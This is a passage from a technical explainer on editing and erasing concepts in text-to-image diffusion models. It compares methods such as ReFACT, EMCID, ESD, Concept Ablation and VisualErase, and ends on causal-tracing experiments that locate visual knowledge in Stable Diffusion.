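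ReFACT feeds "The Prince of Wales" to the encoder, substitutes a trial vector v for the layer's output at "Wales", and lets the remaining blocks compute the end-of-text vector. It then measures the distance d₁ from this vector to the unedited encoder's vector for "Prince William". It also measures the distances d₂, d₃ and so on to a set of contrastive texts, which includes "Prince Charles" and unrelated captions such as "A cat". Gradient descent adjusts v to raise

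p = exp(−d₁) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)

where the sum includes the target. If Charles were the only competitor, and the vector began 5 units from William and 1 unit from Charles, p would be about 0.02. Swapping the two distances would raise it to 0.98. ReFACT stops when p reaches 0.99 or after 100 steps.

(The equation as printed has positive distances in the exponentials and minimises the ratio. That version also rewards closeness to William, but the most distant text, probably the cat, would dominate the sum. The stopping rule fits the version above, in which Charles matters most.)

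In preliminary experiments, Arad and colleagues found the contrastive loss more effective than simply minimising the distance to "Prince William". They also tried using a photograph as the target, since CLIP places images in the same space as text. When they edited "a doctor" towards a picture of a female doctor, the new doctors had similar haircuts, skin colour and poses as well as the same gender. The words "a female doctor" specify only the gender. A photograph is more useful when the target is hard to describe in words, as when a new actor takes over a television character and the actor's name doesn't describe the character's new look.

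ROME's rank-one formula then stores the key with its new value. This changes only the second matrix of one feed-forward layer, which holds 0.24% of the model's parameters. The whole edit takes up to two minutes on an Nvidia A40 graphics card. TIME takes a fraction of a second because it doesn't need to search for a value.

Besides saving time, ROME's formula limits unintended changes to the images, because its matrix C describes the layer's usual inputs. Arad and colleagues also fine-tuned the weight matrix that the formula edits, using their contrastive loss and a general penalty on weight changes, which doesn't take those inputs into account. When they used this method to turn the Tower of Pisa into the Eiffel Tower, "A couple in front of the Tower of Pisa" produced a tower without a couple, and even "The Statue of Liberty" produced the Eiffel Tower.

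ReFACT can redirect "The President of the United States" only to someone the model can already draw. For a new president the model can't draw, Arad and colleagues suggest first using DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the generator on a few photographs and ties the person to a new token. ReFACT can then redirect the title to a phrase containing that token. Their results with this combination are preliminary, and DreamBooth's side effects remain.

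### When the face changes too

Changing one feature of a person is harder than replacing one person with another, such as Charles with William, because the rest of the face has to stay the same. When Arad and colleagues used ReFACT to add glasses to a celebrity, the glasses appeared but the face became someone else's. TIME preserved the face better in the same kind of edit. Moving ReFACT's edit to other layers helped only slightly or not at all.

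The paper does not establish the cause, but it may be the loss, which is computed only from the end-of-text vector, whereas the U-Net uses the vectors of all the tokens. A trial value can bring the end-of-text vector close to the target and still lose details of the face in the vectors for the celebrity's name. TIME takes its targets token by token from a prompt that mentions both the person and the glasses, so those details are more likely to survive.

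An edit can also change the images that related prompts produce without making them show the target, though this is a minor failure. After the edit that changed the president to Joe Biden, the prompts "A president" and "The president" mostly gave the same images as before, but a few seeds that had produced Donald Trump now produced a generic president who was neither man.

### Many concepts at once

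A model's owner will probably need to update more than one fact. Arad and colleagues made 90 edits in sequence with ReFACT and saw only a slight drop in their scores, though one edit, from carnations to foxgloves, had faded after 20. But Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that ReFACT worked poorly beyond 30 edits. The tests differ enough to explain much of the disagreement. Arad and colleagues counted an edit as a success whenever CLIP scored the image as closer to the new description than to the old one. Xiong, Wu and colleagues used a stricter test. They swapped classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for similar classes and measured how confidently an image classifier recognised the new class.

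Their own method, EMCID, finds the new values separately and inserts them together. For each concept it searches for an offset δ to add to the old value at the last token of the subject. Two losses guide the search:

- The text loss is the squared distance between the end-of-text vector of the source prompt, with δ added, and that of the destination prompt.
- The noise loss is the squared difference between the U-Net's noise predictions for the same two prompts. It uses noisy versions of images that the model generated from the destination prompt.

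Both are self-distillation losses, since the unedited model supplies the targets. EMCID minimises the noise loss plus 0.01 times the text loss for 200 gradient steps.

The noise loss deals with a weakness in ReFACT, because it measures what the U-Net does with all the text vectors together. With 100 edits on Stable Diffusion 1.4, however, Xiong and colleagues found that the two losses together did only slightly better than the text loss alone. The noise loss by itself did more damage to concepts that should have stayed the same.

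An editor can also supply photographs instead of a destination prompt. EMCID then trains the offset so that the diffusion model predicts the noise added to those photographs. Xiong and colleagues used this method to correct six ImageNet classes that Stable Diffusion 1.4 couldn't draw properly.

EMCID then inserts all the offsets at once, using a version of MEMIT's formula that weights errors on the new pairs by α and errors on the old pairs by 1 − α. The formula is the same as MEMIT's at α = 0.5, and a larger α favours the edits over the old associations. Xiong and colleagues estimate the statistics of the old keys from image captions, whereas ReFACT uses Wikipedia text. Captions seem the better choice for an encoder that normally receives prompts for pictures.

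By default, EMCID changes the second feed-forward matrix in each of the first 11 blocks, from the lowest to the highest. The last block has to stay unchanged because no attention layer follows its feed-forward layer. A change there at "Wales" can't reach the end-of-text token, so the text loss would have no gradient. For artists' styles, which need smaller changes, EMCID edits only four of the later blocks.

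On one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, the search takes up to 92 seconds per concept, and inserting 300 concepts takes under 10 seconds. Searching for 300 concepts on a single card could therefore take almost eight hours, but the searches can run in parallel on several cards, and the results can be reused.

Xiong and colleagues scaled the method to 1,000 artists' styles. Their sample edits also include the title "Current Prince of Wales". But the method still depends on the phrases that supply the keys. After they erased "Vincent van Gogh", most prompts about his paintings no longer produced his style, but "The Starry Night" needed a separate edit. The method could not erase nudity, because so many different phrases can lead to it. They suggest using UCE for nudity and EMCID for the rest, and the two edits worked together in the same model.

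Liu and Wang (2025), in *Towards Robust and Scalable Knowledge Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, address services that need continual updates. They argue that even one edit can change how the model depicts other named people or things, and that frequent updates make this worse. Their entity-aware text alignment penalises changes to entities that the edit should not affect. For an edit about the Prince of Wales, these would include Prince Harry and the Duchess of Cambridge. They also use a null-space projection, as SPEED does for erasure, to help preserve the model's existing knowledge.

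*ACE* (2025) uses the same technique to erase unsafe concepts. It adds a second projection because unwanted and ordinary concepts can mix again when cross-attention combines them with image features.

### Changing only the word

*Minimal, Local, and Robust* (He, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) introduces EmbEdit, which edits the model before the encoder's first block. The encoder starts by looking up each token's vector, called its word embedding, in a table. EmbEdit changes only the embedding of the edited word. To make "bear" mean a polar bear, it runs the encoder on "a photo of bear" and "a photo of polar bear" and measures the mean squared difference between the two sets of output vectors. Gradient descent then adjusts the embedding of "bear" until the difference falls to 20% or 30% of its starting value.

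The idea rests partly on a probing experiment, in which He and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the colours of objects from CLIP's representations of their names. The classifier was right 90% of the time. This shows that the representations contain information about colour, but not that the image generator uses it. The edits are better evidence that it does, since changing only the embedding changes the picture.

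In Stable Diffusion 1.4, an edit to one token changes 768 numbers. He and colleagues report an average of 0.37 seconds per edit, compared with 89.75 seconds for ReFACT. They also report that ReFACT edits 8.4% of the model, whereas the ReFACT paper gives 0.24%. The smaller figure is more plausible. ReFACT edits the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, which has about 2.4 million entries if the layer widens 768-entry vectors by the usual factor of four. The whole model has roughly a billion parameters.

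EmbEdit doesn't change the model's computation for prompts that contain no edited tokens, so it needs no list of phrases to preserve. Restoring the old embedding row undoes an edit. He and colleagues expect the method to scale to thousands of edits, but they tested batches of at most 70.

The guarantee doesn't help much when the edited token appears in other phrases. To make ice cream strawberry-flavoured by default, EmbEdit changes the embeddings of both "ice" and "cream", which also tints "a bucket of ice" red. The title "Prince of Wales" poses the same problem because it consists of ordinary words. An edit that associates "prince" or "Wales" with William could also change images of Prince Harry or a Welsh landscape. ReFACT can distinguish these uses because it edits a deeper layer, where the vector for "Wales" already depends on the rest of the title.

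EmbEdit can also balance a profession by gender. For "nurse", its loss is the sum of the squared distances to "female nurse" and "male nurse", which is smallest halfway between the two. He et al. use the same loss for race and describe the aim as equal distance from every group. With three or more groups, however, the loss is smallest at the average of their vectors, which may not be equally far from all of them.

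### Training the first block from the last

Erasing a concept must affect more than a single word. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) train the whole first block of CLIP's text encoder, roughly 7 million weights. They chose this block because *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) had traced visual attributes to its attention layer. The 2023 paper's method, DiffQuickFix, edits that layer in closed form.

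Lee and colleagues first tried pushing the first block's own output for nudity-related prompts towards random vectors. This suppressed the nudity but ruined other images, and the CLIP score for ordinary captions fell from 0.310 to 0.187. They attribute the damage to early blocks computing general features that many unrelated concepts share.

Their method, HiRM, therefore changes the first block but applies the loss to the output of the last, where the encoder has combined the words into a more specific meaning. For a prompt with T tokens and final vectors hₜ, it minimises

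(1/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − c gₜ‖²

and keeps every other block fixed. In one version, each gₜ is a random vector of length 1 and c is 500, so the concept's name leads nowhere in particular. In the other, gₜ comes from a substitute, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh", and c is 1.

Nudity has no obvious substitute, so Lee and colleagues construct one. They subtract the vectors for prompts such as "woman in the apartment" from those for matching prompts such as "naked woman in the apartment", then subtract this difference from the vectors of a nudity-related prompt. The result should describe the same scene without the nudity.

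HiRM trains for 15 to 50 epochs, depending on the task and the version. It needs 1.6 GB of graphics memory, while the methods in the same comparison that train the image generator need 9 to 29 GB. It uses no list of concepts to preserve. However, its loss treats every token alike, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this may suppress information unrelated to the erased concept.

### Generators with a second encoder

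Lee and colleagues also tested whether the edited encoder works in another generator. They took a CLIP encoder from which the random version of HiRM had erased nudity and put it into FLUX.1 dev without further training. The test prompts came from Ring-A-Bell, an attack designed to make models produce nudity after it has been erased. The original FLUX produced nudity in 87% to 88% of cases, depending on the prompt set. The rate was 38% to 44% with the HiRM encoder and 52% to 64% with an encoder edited by DiffQuickFix. FLUX's CLIP score for ordinary captions stayed at 0.308 with the HiRM encoder.

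The edit also works in FLUX, but it is much less effective. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same version of HiRM had cut the rate on these attacks to about 2% or less. The difference is probably due to T5. FLUX takes only one summary vector per prompt from CLIP and gets its token vectors from T5, which HiRM doesn't edit. An edited CLIP encoder is therefore more useful in FLUX as a supplement to other methods. When Lee and colleagues combined it with EraseAnything, a method that fine-tunes FLUX itself, the rate on one set of Ring-A-Bell prompts fell from 29% to 3%.

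In models with two text encoders, EmbEdit changes the word's embedding in both. This means changing 2,048 numbers in SDXL (768 and 1,280) and 4,864 in FLUX (768 in CLIP and 4,096 in T5). In FLUX, the edit worked in 98% of images for the edited prompt but only 68% for related prompts.

ReFACT's efficacy fell from 76% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 51% on SDXL when He and colleagues tested many edits in one model. They used settings recommended for the older model, so SDXL's second encoder may not fully explain the drop. In FLUX, ReFACT would need a different loss for T5, which was trained on text alone and, unlike CLIP, has no end-of-text vector trained to summarise a prompt.

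## Edits trained on the noise prediction, and steering without new weights

A closed-form edit sets what a layer outputs for certain text vectors, and most encoder edits change the text vectors themselves. Both rely on the rest of the network to turn the change into the intended picture. An editor can instead set a target for the noise prediction and use gradient descent to find weights that produce it. This takes longer, but it can change any weight in the network, including those that are not applied to the text vectors.

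### A target that leads away from the concept

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. The method starts from probabilities. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model generates the image x, and P(c | x) the probability that the concept c describes that image. ESD aims for a model with

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η

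where η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose two images are equally likely at first, and "Van Gogh" describes one with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.1. With η = 1 the second image becomes eight times as likely as the first, and with η = 3 it becomes 512 times as likely.

Nobody can compute these probabilities for a real image, but a diffusion model only needs their gradients. Its noise prediction estimates the gradient of log P(x), up to a negative factor that depends on the step. Bayes' rule gives P(c | x) = P(x | c)P(c)/P(x), and P(c) doesn't depend on the image, so

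∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P(x) − η[∇log P(x | c) − ∇log P(x)]

Replacing each gradient with the matching noise prediction gives ESD's training target:

target = e(no prompt) − η[e(concept) − e(no prompt)]

This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with a weight of −η. ESD trains the model so that the concept's name steers its prediction away from the concept, as negative guidance would.

At each training step, the model being edited generates a partly denoised image from the concept's name. A frozen copy of the original model then makes two noise predictions for that image, one with the name and one with an empty prompt, which are combined into the target. Gradient descent reduces the squared difference between the target and the edited model's own prediction for the name. ESD repeats this 1,000 times with one image per step. It needs the concept's name but no photographs or substitute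 concept.

For a single number in the noise prediction, if e(no prompt) is 0.2, e(concept) is 0.5 and η is 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. With a guidance weight of 7.5, the original model's guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. After the edit, it is 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.3) = −2.05. Guidance multiplies the change of 0.6 in the prediction into a change of 4.5 in the number the sampler uses. This calculation assumes that e(no prompt) stays at 0.2, although nothing in ESD's loss keeps it there.

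A larger η erases more of the target concept but also does more damage to the model's other images. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, η = 1 removed 83% of the detected nudity and lowered an image classifier's accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%. The figures were 88% and 14% with η = 3, and 92% and 34% with η = 10.

The formula for P_new covers every image the model makes, but the loss trains only the prediction conditioned on the concept's name. In *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) argue that ESD therefore suppresses a concept mainly for prompts close to that name.

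The target also leads away from Van Gogh without leading towards anything in particular. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to map an erased concept to something completely unrelated. It also describes an alternative, Safe self-Distillation Diffusion, which trains the prediction for the concept to match the prediction without a prompt. In the example, the target would then be 0.2, and guidance would leave it at 0.2 because the two predictions no longer differ. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) speculates that the negative target is also to blame for ESD's results on nudity.

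### Which weights ESD trains

ESD comes in two versions with the same loss. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers of the U-Net. ESD-u trains all the other U-Net layers, including the self-attention layers, through which different parts of the image exchange information. The "u" stands for "unconditional" and refers to the layers, since both versions train the prediction for the concept's name.

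Later papers describe this inconsistently. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for erasure, describes ESD as modifying cross-attention. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists the options as cross-attention and "non-attention" modules, which would leave self-attention out of both. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) says only that ESD-u fine-tunes the U-Net's weights. Anyone comparing published "ESD" scores has to check which version produced them, because the two behave differently.

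Cross-attention layers respond to the words of the prompt, whereas the other layers help draw a car whether or not the prompt contains "car". ESD-x therefore removes Van Gogh's style when a prompt names him and hardly affects other painters' styles. ESD-u also removes features of his style from other painters' pictures. This is a defect when erasing one artist but useful when erasing nudity, which a model can produce from prompts that never mention it. Gandikota's team therefore recommend ESD-x for named styles and ESD-u for nudity and objects.

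### A broader concept as the destination

Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) describe Concept Ablation in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The editor chooses an anchor, a broader or similar concept that will replace the target. For example, "cat" replaces "Grumpy Cat", and "painting" replaces "Van Gogh painting".

To erase Grumpy Cat, they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats and used the original model to make 1,000 images from them. They then inserted "Grumpy" into each prompt and trained the model to minimise the difference

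‖e(x, "a cute little cat") − e(x, "a cute little Grumpy Cat")‖

on noisy versions x of the cat images. The first prediction serves as a fixed target. In principle it should come from a frozen copy of the original, as in ESD. To save time and memory, Kumari's group take it from the model being edited and block the gradient through it, on the assumption that its idea of a cat changes little during training. They also add the ordinary training loss on the cat images, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat" and the edit could otherwise damage cats in general.

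If the anchor's prediction in the earlier example is 0.4, the concept's prediction moves from 0.5 to 0.4 and the guided prediction becomes 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.7. The unedited model uses the same guided prediction for the anchor, so the edit's target is a picture the model can already make. TIME has the same aim, but it matches the outputs of individual layers without checking how they affect the rest of the network.

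Kumari and colleagues also tried pairing the Grumpy Cat prompts with ordinary cat images and training the model in the normal way, to predict the noise actually added. Training converged more slowly than with their usual method, which takes about five minutes per concept, and the results were no better and sometimes worse.

The choice of weights matters here too. Training only the word embeddings worked at least as well as training the cross-attention layers when the name was spelled correctly, but a slight misspelling brought Grumpy Cat back. Training the cross-attention layers was more robust to misspellings. To stop the model from reproducing particular training images, the group had to train the whole U-Net. Across eight memorised images, the share of outputs that nearly copied the original fell from 60.1% to 0.3%.

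### Raising the loss, or subtracting what the model learned

Gradient ascent is a cruder method. Training normally lowers the model's error on images of a concept, so an editor can run it in the opposite direction and raise the error. Kumari's group tested a version that minimises

max(1 − L, 0) + λ‖change in weights‖

where L is the ordinary training loss on images of the concept. The first term stops pushing once the loss reaches 1, and the second limits the damage elsewhere. The editor needs images of the concept, which the model can generate, but doesn't have to choose an anchor.

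A prediction can be wrong in many ways, and only some of them lead to a clean picture. With longer training, the model drew increasingly noisy images, and the damage spread to related concepts. After the group erased the Star Wars robot R2D2 in this way, BB8, another robot from the same films, changed more than it did under Concept Ablation. Lu and colleagues nevertheless found in their tests that gradient ascent makes a concept hard to recover.

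Task vectors avoid running training backwards. The method comes from work on classifiers and language models. Fine-tune a model on a task, record how its weights changed, and add that change to strengthen the skill or subtract it to weaken the skill. Pham and colleagues apply this to the U-Net by first making the model better at the concept they want to remove:

τ = W_tuned − W and W_new = W − ατ

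If fine-tuning on Van Gogh images moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, its entry in τ is 0.03, and subtracting α = 2 times that entry from the original weight gives 0.44. The fine-tuning uses an empty caption for every image, so the change doesn't depend on any particular wording.

Pham and colleagues first tested the idea on a toy model of handwritten digits whose "prompt" was a list of eight numbers, few enough that they could search a whole grid of prompts. After they fine-tuned the model to draw other digits for the 0 prompt, some other prompts still produced a 0 with very high probability. When they subtracted a task vector, that probability was lower at every grid resolution they tried. The result supports the reasoning, but a model that draws ten digits has far fewer overlapping concepts than Stable Diffusion.

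In the full model, α is hard to choose. A small value stops the concept's name from producing it but leaves other inputs that still do, and a large value harms unrelated pictures. The group therefore collect 100 artificial word embeddings that make the original model draw the concept, some close to its name and some far from it. They raise α until none of these embeddings works well, while checking six unrelated concepts. They leave some layers unedited if that gives a better compromise. The edit is only a subtraction, but the fine-tuning and the search for embeddings both require training.

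### Small modules that learn the erasure

ESD and Concept Ablation overwrite the model's weights. An editor can also freeze those weights and train a small addition. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, introduce SPM, which changes a layer's output from Wx to

y = Wx + (rᵀx)s

Both r and s are trained vectors. The value rᵀx sets how strongly the erasure acts on the input x, and s is the direction in which it moves the output. The addition is equivalent to changing W by the rank-one matrix srᵀ. ROME's edit has the same form, but SPM finds its change by training on the noise prediction. An SPM can add as little as 0.05% to the model's size.

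The erasing loss uses ESD's target with a substitute concept in place of the empty prompt:

target = e(substitute) − η[e(concept) − e(substitute)]

With η = 0, the prediction for the concept becomes the same as the prediction for the substitute. A second loss keeps the predictions for other text vectors unchanged. SPM samples those vectors less often the higher their cosine similarity to the concept, so training protects distant concepts firmly and lets synonyms change. This serves the same purpose as UCE's preserve list without requiring anyone to write one, but it gives little protection to concepts close to the edited one.

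When an editor installs several SPMs together, each has a gate that scales its effect for each prompt. The gate's value is either the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the concept or the share of the concept's tokens that appear in the prompt, whichever is larger. For "The swirling night sky above the village, in the style of Van Gogh", the similarity is 0.46, but both words of the name appear, so the SPM applies at full strength. "The Starry Night" shares no words with "Van Gogh", so the gate's value is the similarity.

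An SPM trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 also works without retraining in other models derived from it. Lyu and colleagues used seven diffusion models in their experiments. The vectors r and s have to fit the layers they join, so an SPM can't be transferred unchanged to a model with a different architecture.

*MACE* (2024) combines modules with a closed-form edit to erase many concepts. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) describes the method in three stages. MACE first adjusts the cross-attention layers with a formula, much as UCE does. For each concept, it then trains a separate LoRA module (a low-rank addition to the weights) to weaken the parts of the attention maps that correspond to that concept. Finally, another formula merges the modules with as little interference between them as possible. The editor therefore trains once per concept but ends up with a single set of weights.

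*Receler* (2023) instead adds a small "eraser" after each cross-attention layer and trains it on a negative target like ESD's, leaving the original weights unchanged.

### Pictures as supervision

The methods so far define a concept mainly by its name. Two methods of 2026 use reference pictures as well, for different reasons.

*Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TICoE, a method meant to cover more ways of expressing a concept. It uses GPT-5 to generate varied descriptions, such as "gothic church" and "church tower" for "church". At each training step it takes a random weighted average of their text vectors. The weights are positive and add up to one, so the average lies among the descriptions' vectors. A point between two prompts' vectors may not correspond to any prompt, so Li and colleagues go too far in saying that this guarantees a valid blend of meanings.

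(Their account of the weights also contains a slip. They draw them from a Dirichlet distribution with concentration 1/τ and say that a high τ makes the weights nearly equal. With that formula, a high τ concentrates the weight on a few descriptions.)

TICoE also generates reference images of the concept, adds noise to them and runs them through a small transformer at three scales. It trains this transformer together with the U-Net to separate the concept from things that look similar, such as a gun from a camera. TICoE still uses ESD's target, with the blended vectors as the concept, so the reference images change where it applies the target but don't specify what the model should draw instead.

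Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, do specify this. For each picture that shows the concept, they make an edited counterpart with the same layout but without the concept. A Van Gogh becomes a realistic scene, Taylor Swift's face becomes an invented one, and a nude figure gets clothes. Let z₁ be the compressed original, z₂ the compressed counterpart and ε the added noise. The noisy original is

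z = αz₁ + σε

where α and σ depend on the step. A noise prediction e implies that the clean picture is (z − σe)/α. Setting this equal to z₂ and solving for e gives

target = (z − αz₂)/σ = ε + (α/σ)(z₁ − z₂)

The second form shows that the model must learn to treat the difference between the two pictures as if it were more noise to remove. With α = 0.8, σ = 0.6, ε = 0.2, z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0.5, the noisy value is 0.92 and the target is about 0.87. Subtracting σ times the target from the noisy value and dividing by α gives 0.5, the counterpart's value.

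VisualErase trains the prediction with the prompt and the prediction without one towards the same target. If both reach it, there is no difference between them for guidance to amplify, and the model moves towards the counterpart at any guidance weight. ESD instead relies on guidance to push its prediction further away from the concept. Changing the prediction without a prompt could affect every image the model makes, so VisualErase adds a loss that keeps both predictions on the counterparts close to the original model's.

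For Van Gogh's style in Stable Diffusion 1.4, Xiang and colleagues used 1,000 pairs made from 100 source images. A classifier recognised the style in 76% of the original model's images and in none after the edit. The FID for ordinary captions rose slightly, from 14.0 to 14.7. They also report that attempts to recover the style failed, including one that uses no text. These are the inventors' own tests on one artist, but the method directly addresses the gap in ESD's derivation, because it trains the model on pictures of the concept even when no prompt names it.

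The drawback is that this method needs paired data. For removing nudity, each picture has an obvious counterpart, and Xiang's group needed only 109 pairs. The right counterpart for a picture of a church is less clear.

### Steering during generation

An operator can also leave all the weights alone and change the computation each time the model makes an image. The oldest way is a negative prompt, which names something the picture should not contain. Software usually puts it in place of the empty prompt in the guidance formula:

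guided prediction = e(negative) + w[e(prompt) − e(negative)]

If the user's prompt and the operator's negative prompt are both just the concept's name, the two predictions are equal and the guided prediction is e(concept), which is 0.5 in the earlier example. The negative prompt cancels the guidance but does not turn the image away from the concept. ESD gives −2.05 in the same case. Safe Latent Diffusion is stronger than a negative prompt because it adds a separate push away from the unwanted concept.

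Gandikota and colleagues compared these methods for five modern artists and art series. Thirteen people looked at real works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that another image was by the same artist. Images from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 3.21. Negative prompts lowered this to 2.22, Safe Latent Diffusion to 2.00 and ESD-x to 1.12. All three methods use the model's own predictions to move away from the style, but ESD-x lowered the score most.

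Other steering methods work inside the network. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ActErase*, replace some of the activations in the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5:

1. They run the model on a prompt with the unwanted concept and on a prompt without it, and record the activations in both cases.
2. They score how important each activation is in each run, using its size and the layer's weights.
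3. They mark the places where the score is higher with the concept than without it, provided the lower score also passes a threshold.
4. During later generation, they put averaged activations from the harmless run into the marked places and leave the rest alone.

Causal tracing in language models also copies activations from one run into another, but it does so to find out which activations matter, while ActErase uses the copying as the intervention. For several concepts, ActErase combines the marked places and averages the replacements where they overlap.

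On 4,703 prompts from I2P, a detector found 665 exposed body parts in the original model's images, 182 with UCE, 123 with ESD and 6 with ActErase. ActErase's FID for ordinary captions was slightly better than the original model's (16.65 against 17.00), although its CLIP score was lower (30.4 against 31.4). The comparison is less reliable for AdaVD, whose FID of 163 means its images were badly broken and suggests a problem with that run. But UCE and ESD have plausible scores for image quality, and ActErase does far better than either on nudity.

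ActErase marks individual activations, but a single activation may contribute to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to separate these concepts. It rewrites an activation vector as a sum of directions, called features, with only a few from a long list active at once. Ideally, one feature represents a painter's brushwork and another represents trees. An operator can then set the brushwork feature to zero, add up the remaining features and pass the result to the next layer. SAeUron, a method from 2025, does this with activations from Stable Diffusion's cross-attention blocks. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) also uses the autoencoder to recognise when the unwanted concept is present.

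Training the autoencoder requires a large collection of activations, but the operator can reuse it for another concept. This works only if the new concept has its own features. If nudity shares features with swimming or portraits, suppressing those features will also affect pictures of swimmers and portraits.

### When a removable change is still an edit

Whether a method edits the model is better judged by whether anyone who loads the weights and runs the model in the ordinary way gets the new output than by whether the change is permanent. ESD, Concept Ablation and task vectors meet this test. Negative prompts, ActErase and sparse-autoencoder steering don't, because someone has to carry out an extra step for each image. Model edits can still be reversible. Anyone who kept the old row of the embedding table can undo EmbEdit, and adding a task vector back restores the original weights.

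A small module may or may not count as an edit. One that always adds srᵀ to W becomes an ordinary edit when someone computes W + srᵀ and distributes the result. MACE ends with such a merge. No single matrix can replace an SPM whose gate depends on the prompt. If the gated module comes with the model and runs by default, it is reasonable to call it an edit, but a weakly protected one, since the recipient can restore the original model by deleting the module.

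Even a merged edit can be undone. Users have no filter to switch off, and Gandikota and colleagues claim that they can't circumvent ESD even if they have the weights. But Kumari and colleagues point out that someone with full access to the weights can train an erased concept back in. And if the developer has already published the original model, anyone can still obtain it, so changing the weights protects most when the developer does it before the first release.

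### Cost and reach beside closed-form edits

Closed-form edits are much faster to make. TIME and UCE take seconds at most, whereas Concept Ablation takes minutes for one concept. Preparing data can take far longer. Lyu and colleagues report that Selective Amnesia, another training method, needs over 80 GPU hours just to generate its images. For a service that makes millions of pictures, though, a few minutes of training matter less than a little extra computation on every picture. Safe Latent Diffusion's extra prediction, for example, requires running the network three times per step instead of twice.

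The stronger reason to train is that training can affect a concept that no word in the prompt calls for. A closed-form edit of cross-attention acts through the text vectors that the editor listed and others that resemble them, so it suits a name such as "Kelly McKernan" better than nudity. ESD-u, task vectors and VisualErase can go further because they also change the layers that build the image.

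That wider reach makes side effects harder to control. SPEED can guarantee that certain outputs of a layer won't change, whereas a trained edit has only a penalty measured on the examples the editor sampled or, in ESD, no protection at all. Later requests are also simpler to add with a formula or a separate module than with a method that must retrain the whole model.

### Generators that share attention between text and image

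Diffusion transformers such as FLUX have joint layers that mix text and image, so a closed-form edit no longer has fixed inputs. A trained edit doesn't need them, because its target is defined on the network's final output.

These models predict a velocity v instead of the noise, but ESD's target carries over exactly. If the noisy image is z = (1 − t)x + tε and the velocity is v = ε − x, then the noise is z + (1 − t)v. The two weights in ESD's target, 1 + η and −η, add up to one, so the z terms combine into a single z. The target for the velocity is then

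v(no prompt) − η[v(concept) − v(no prompt)]

The choice between ESD-x and ESD-u has no such direct equivalent, because there are no separate cross-attention layers to train or leave out. An editor could train only the weights that handle text tokens, but these also process information from the image, so training them targets a name less specifically.

*FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a method that adds a penalty to the velocity version of ESD's loss. The penalty reduces attention to the concept's tokens, so training can target the concept's name even without a cross-attention layer. A second level of the optimisation preserves unrelated concepts. The paper also describes DVE, a training-free steering method that treats a concept as a direction in the velocity.

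Researchers are also moving away from fixed targets. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure as optimising a reward. *FlowErase-OPD* uses on-policy distillation, in which the edited model generates samples and learns from a teacher's predictions on them. ESD already trained on partly denoised images from the model being edited, so on-policy distillation differs less from ESD than its name suggests.

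## Causal experiments on where visual knowledge sits

The editing methods described so far change different parts of the same model, from the cross-attention matrices to the text encoder's embedding table. If Stable Diffusion stored Van Gogh's style in one place, that would seem the natural place to edit. Causal experiments test for such a place by changing something inside a running model and checking how the picture changes.

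### Corrupting a name and restoring one layer

*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* brought causal tracing from language models to Stable Diffusion 1.4. For a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", the experiment compares three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model makes the picture as usual, and the experimenters record what each layer returns.
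2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the word embeddings of "Van Gogh", and the picture loses the style.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite one layer's output with the output recorded in the clean run. In the U-Net, they do this at every denoising step.

If the style returns in the third run, the restored output carries enough information to bring it back. The experimenters tested 70 layers of the U-Net, counting self-attention, cross-attention, feed-forward layers and residual blocks separately. They also tested the 24 layers of the text encoder, restoring the vector at a single token.

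Their probe captions covered four visual attributes. For objects, 168 captions put 24 things in seven locations, as in "a photo of a vase in a room". Another 560 combined 80 objects with seven artistic styles, 560 combined the same objects with seven colours, and 56 described 14 animals doing four actions. The group also wrote captions about viewpoint and number but left them out because the unedited model often got these wrong, so there was nothing reliable to restore.

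Experiments on language models measure restoration by the probability of the right answer, while the diffusion-model experiments use the CLIP score between the restored image and the caption. A layer's indirect effect is strictly the restored image's score minus the corrupted image's score, but the corrupted score is the same for every layer, so the experimenters used the restored score alone. To set a threshold for successful restoration, they looked at images for ten captions per attribute and marked the layers that restored the right picture. They then averaged the CLIP score for each layer that worked on all ten captions and used the lowest average as the threshold.

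Dropping the corrupted score doesn't change the ranking of the layers for a caption, but it makes the threshold a rather crude test. CLIP compares the image with the whole caption, so showing a house raises the score even if the style is wrong. Some captions may therefore pass the threshold with little of the style restored.

### Many layers in the U-Net, one in the encoder

In the U-Net, many layers could each restore the correct image on their own. These layers were most common in the upsampling half of the network, and they differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. One residual block restored objects, and one feed-forward layer restored colours.

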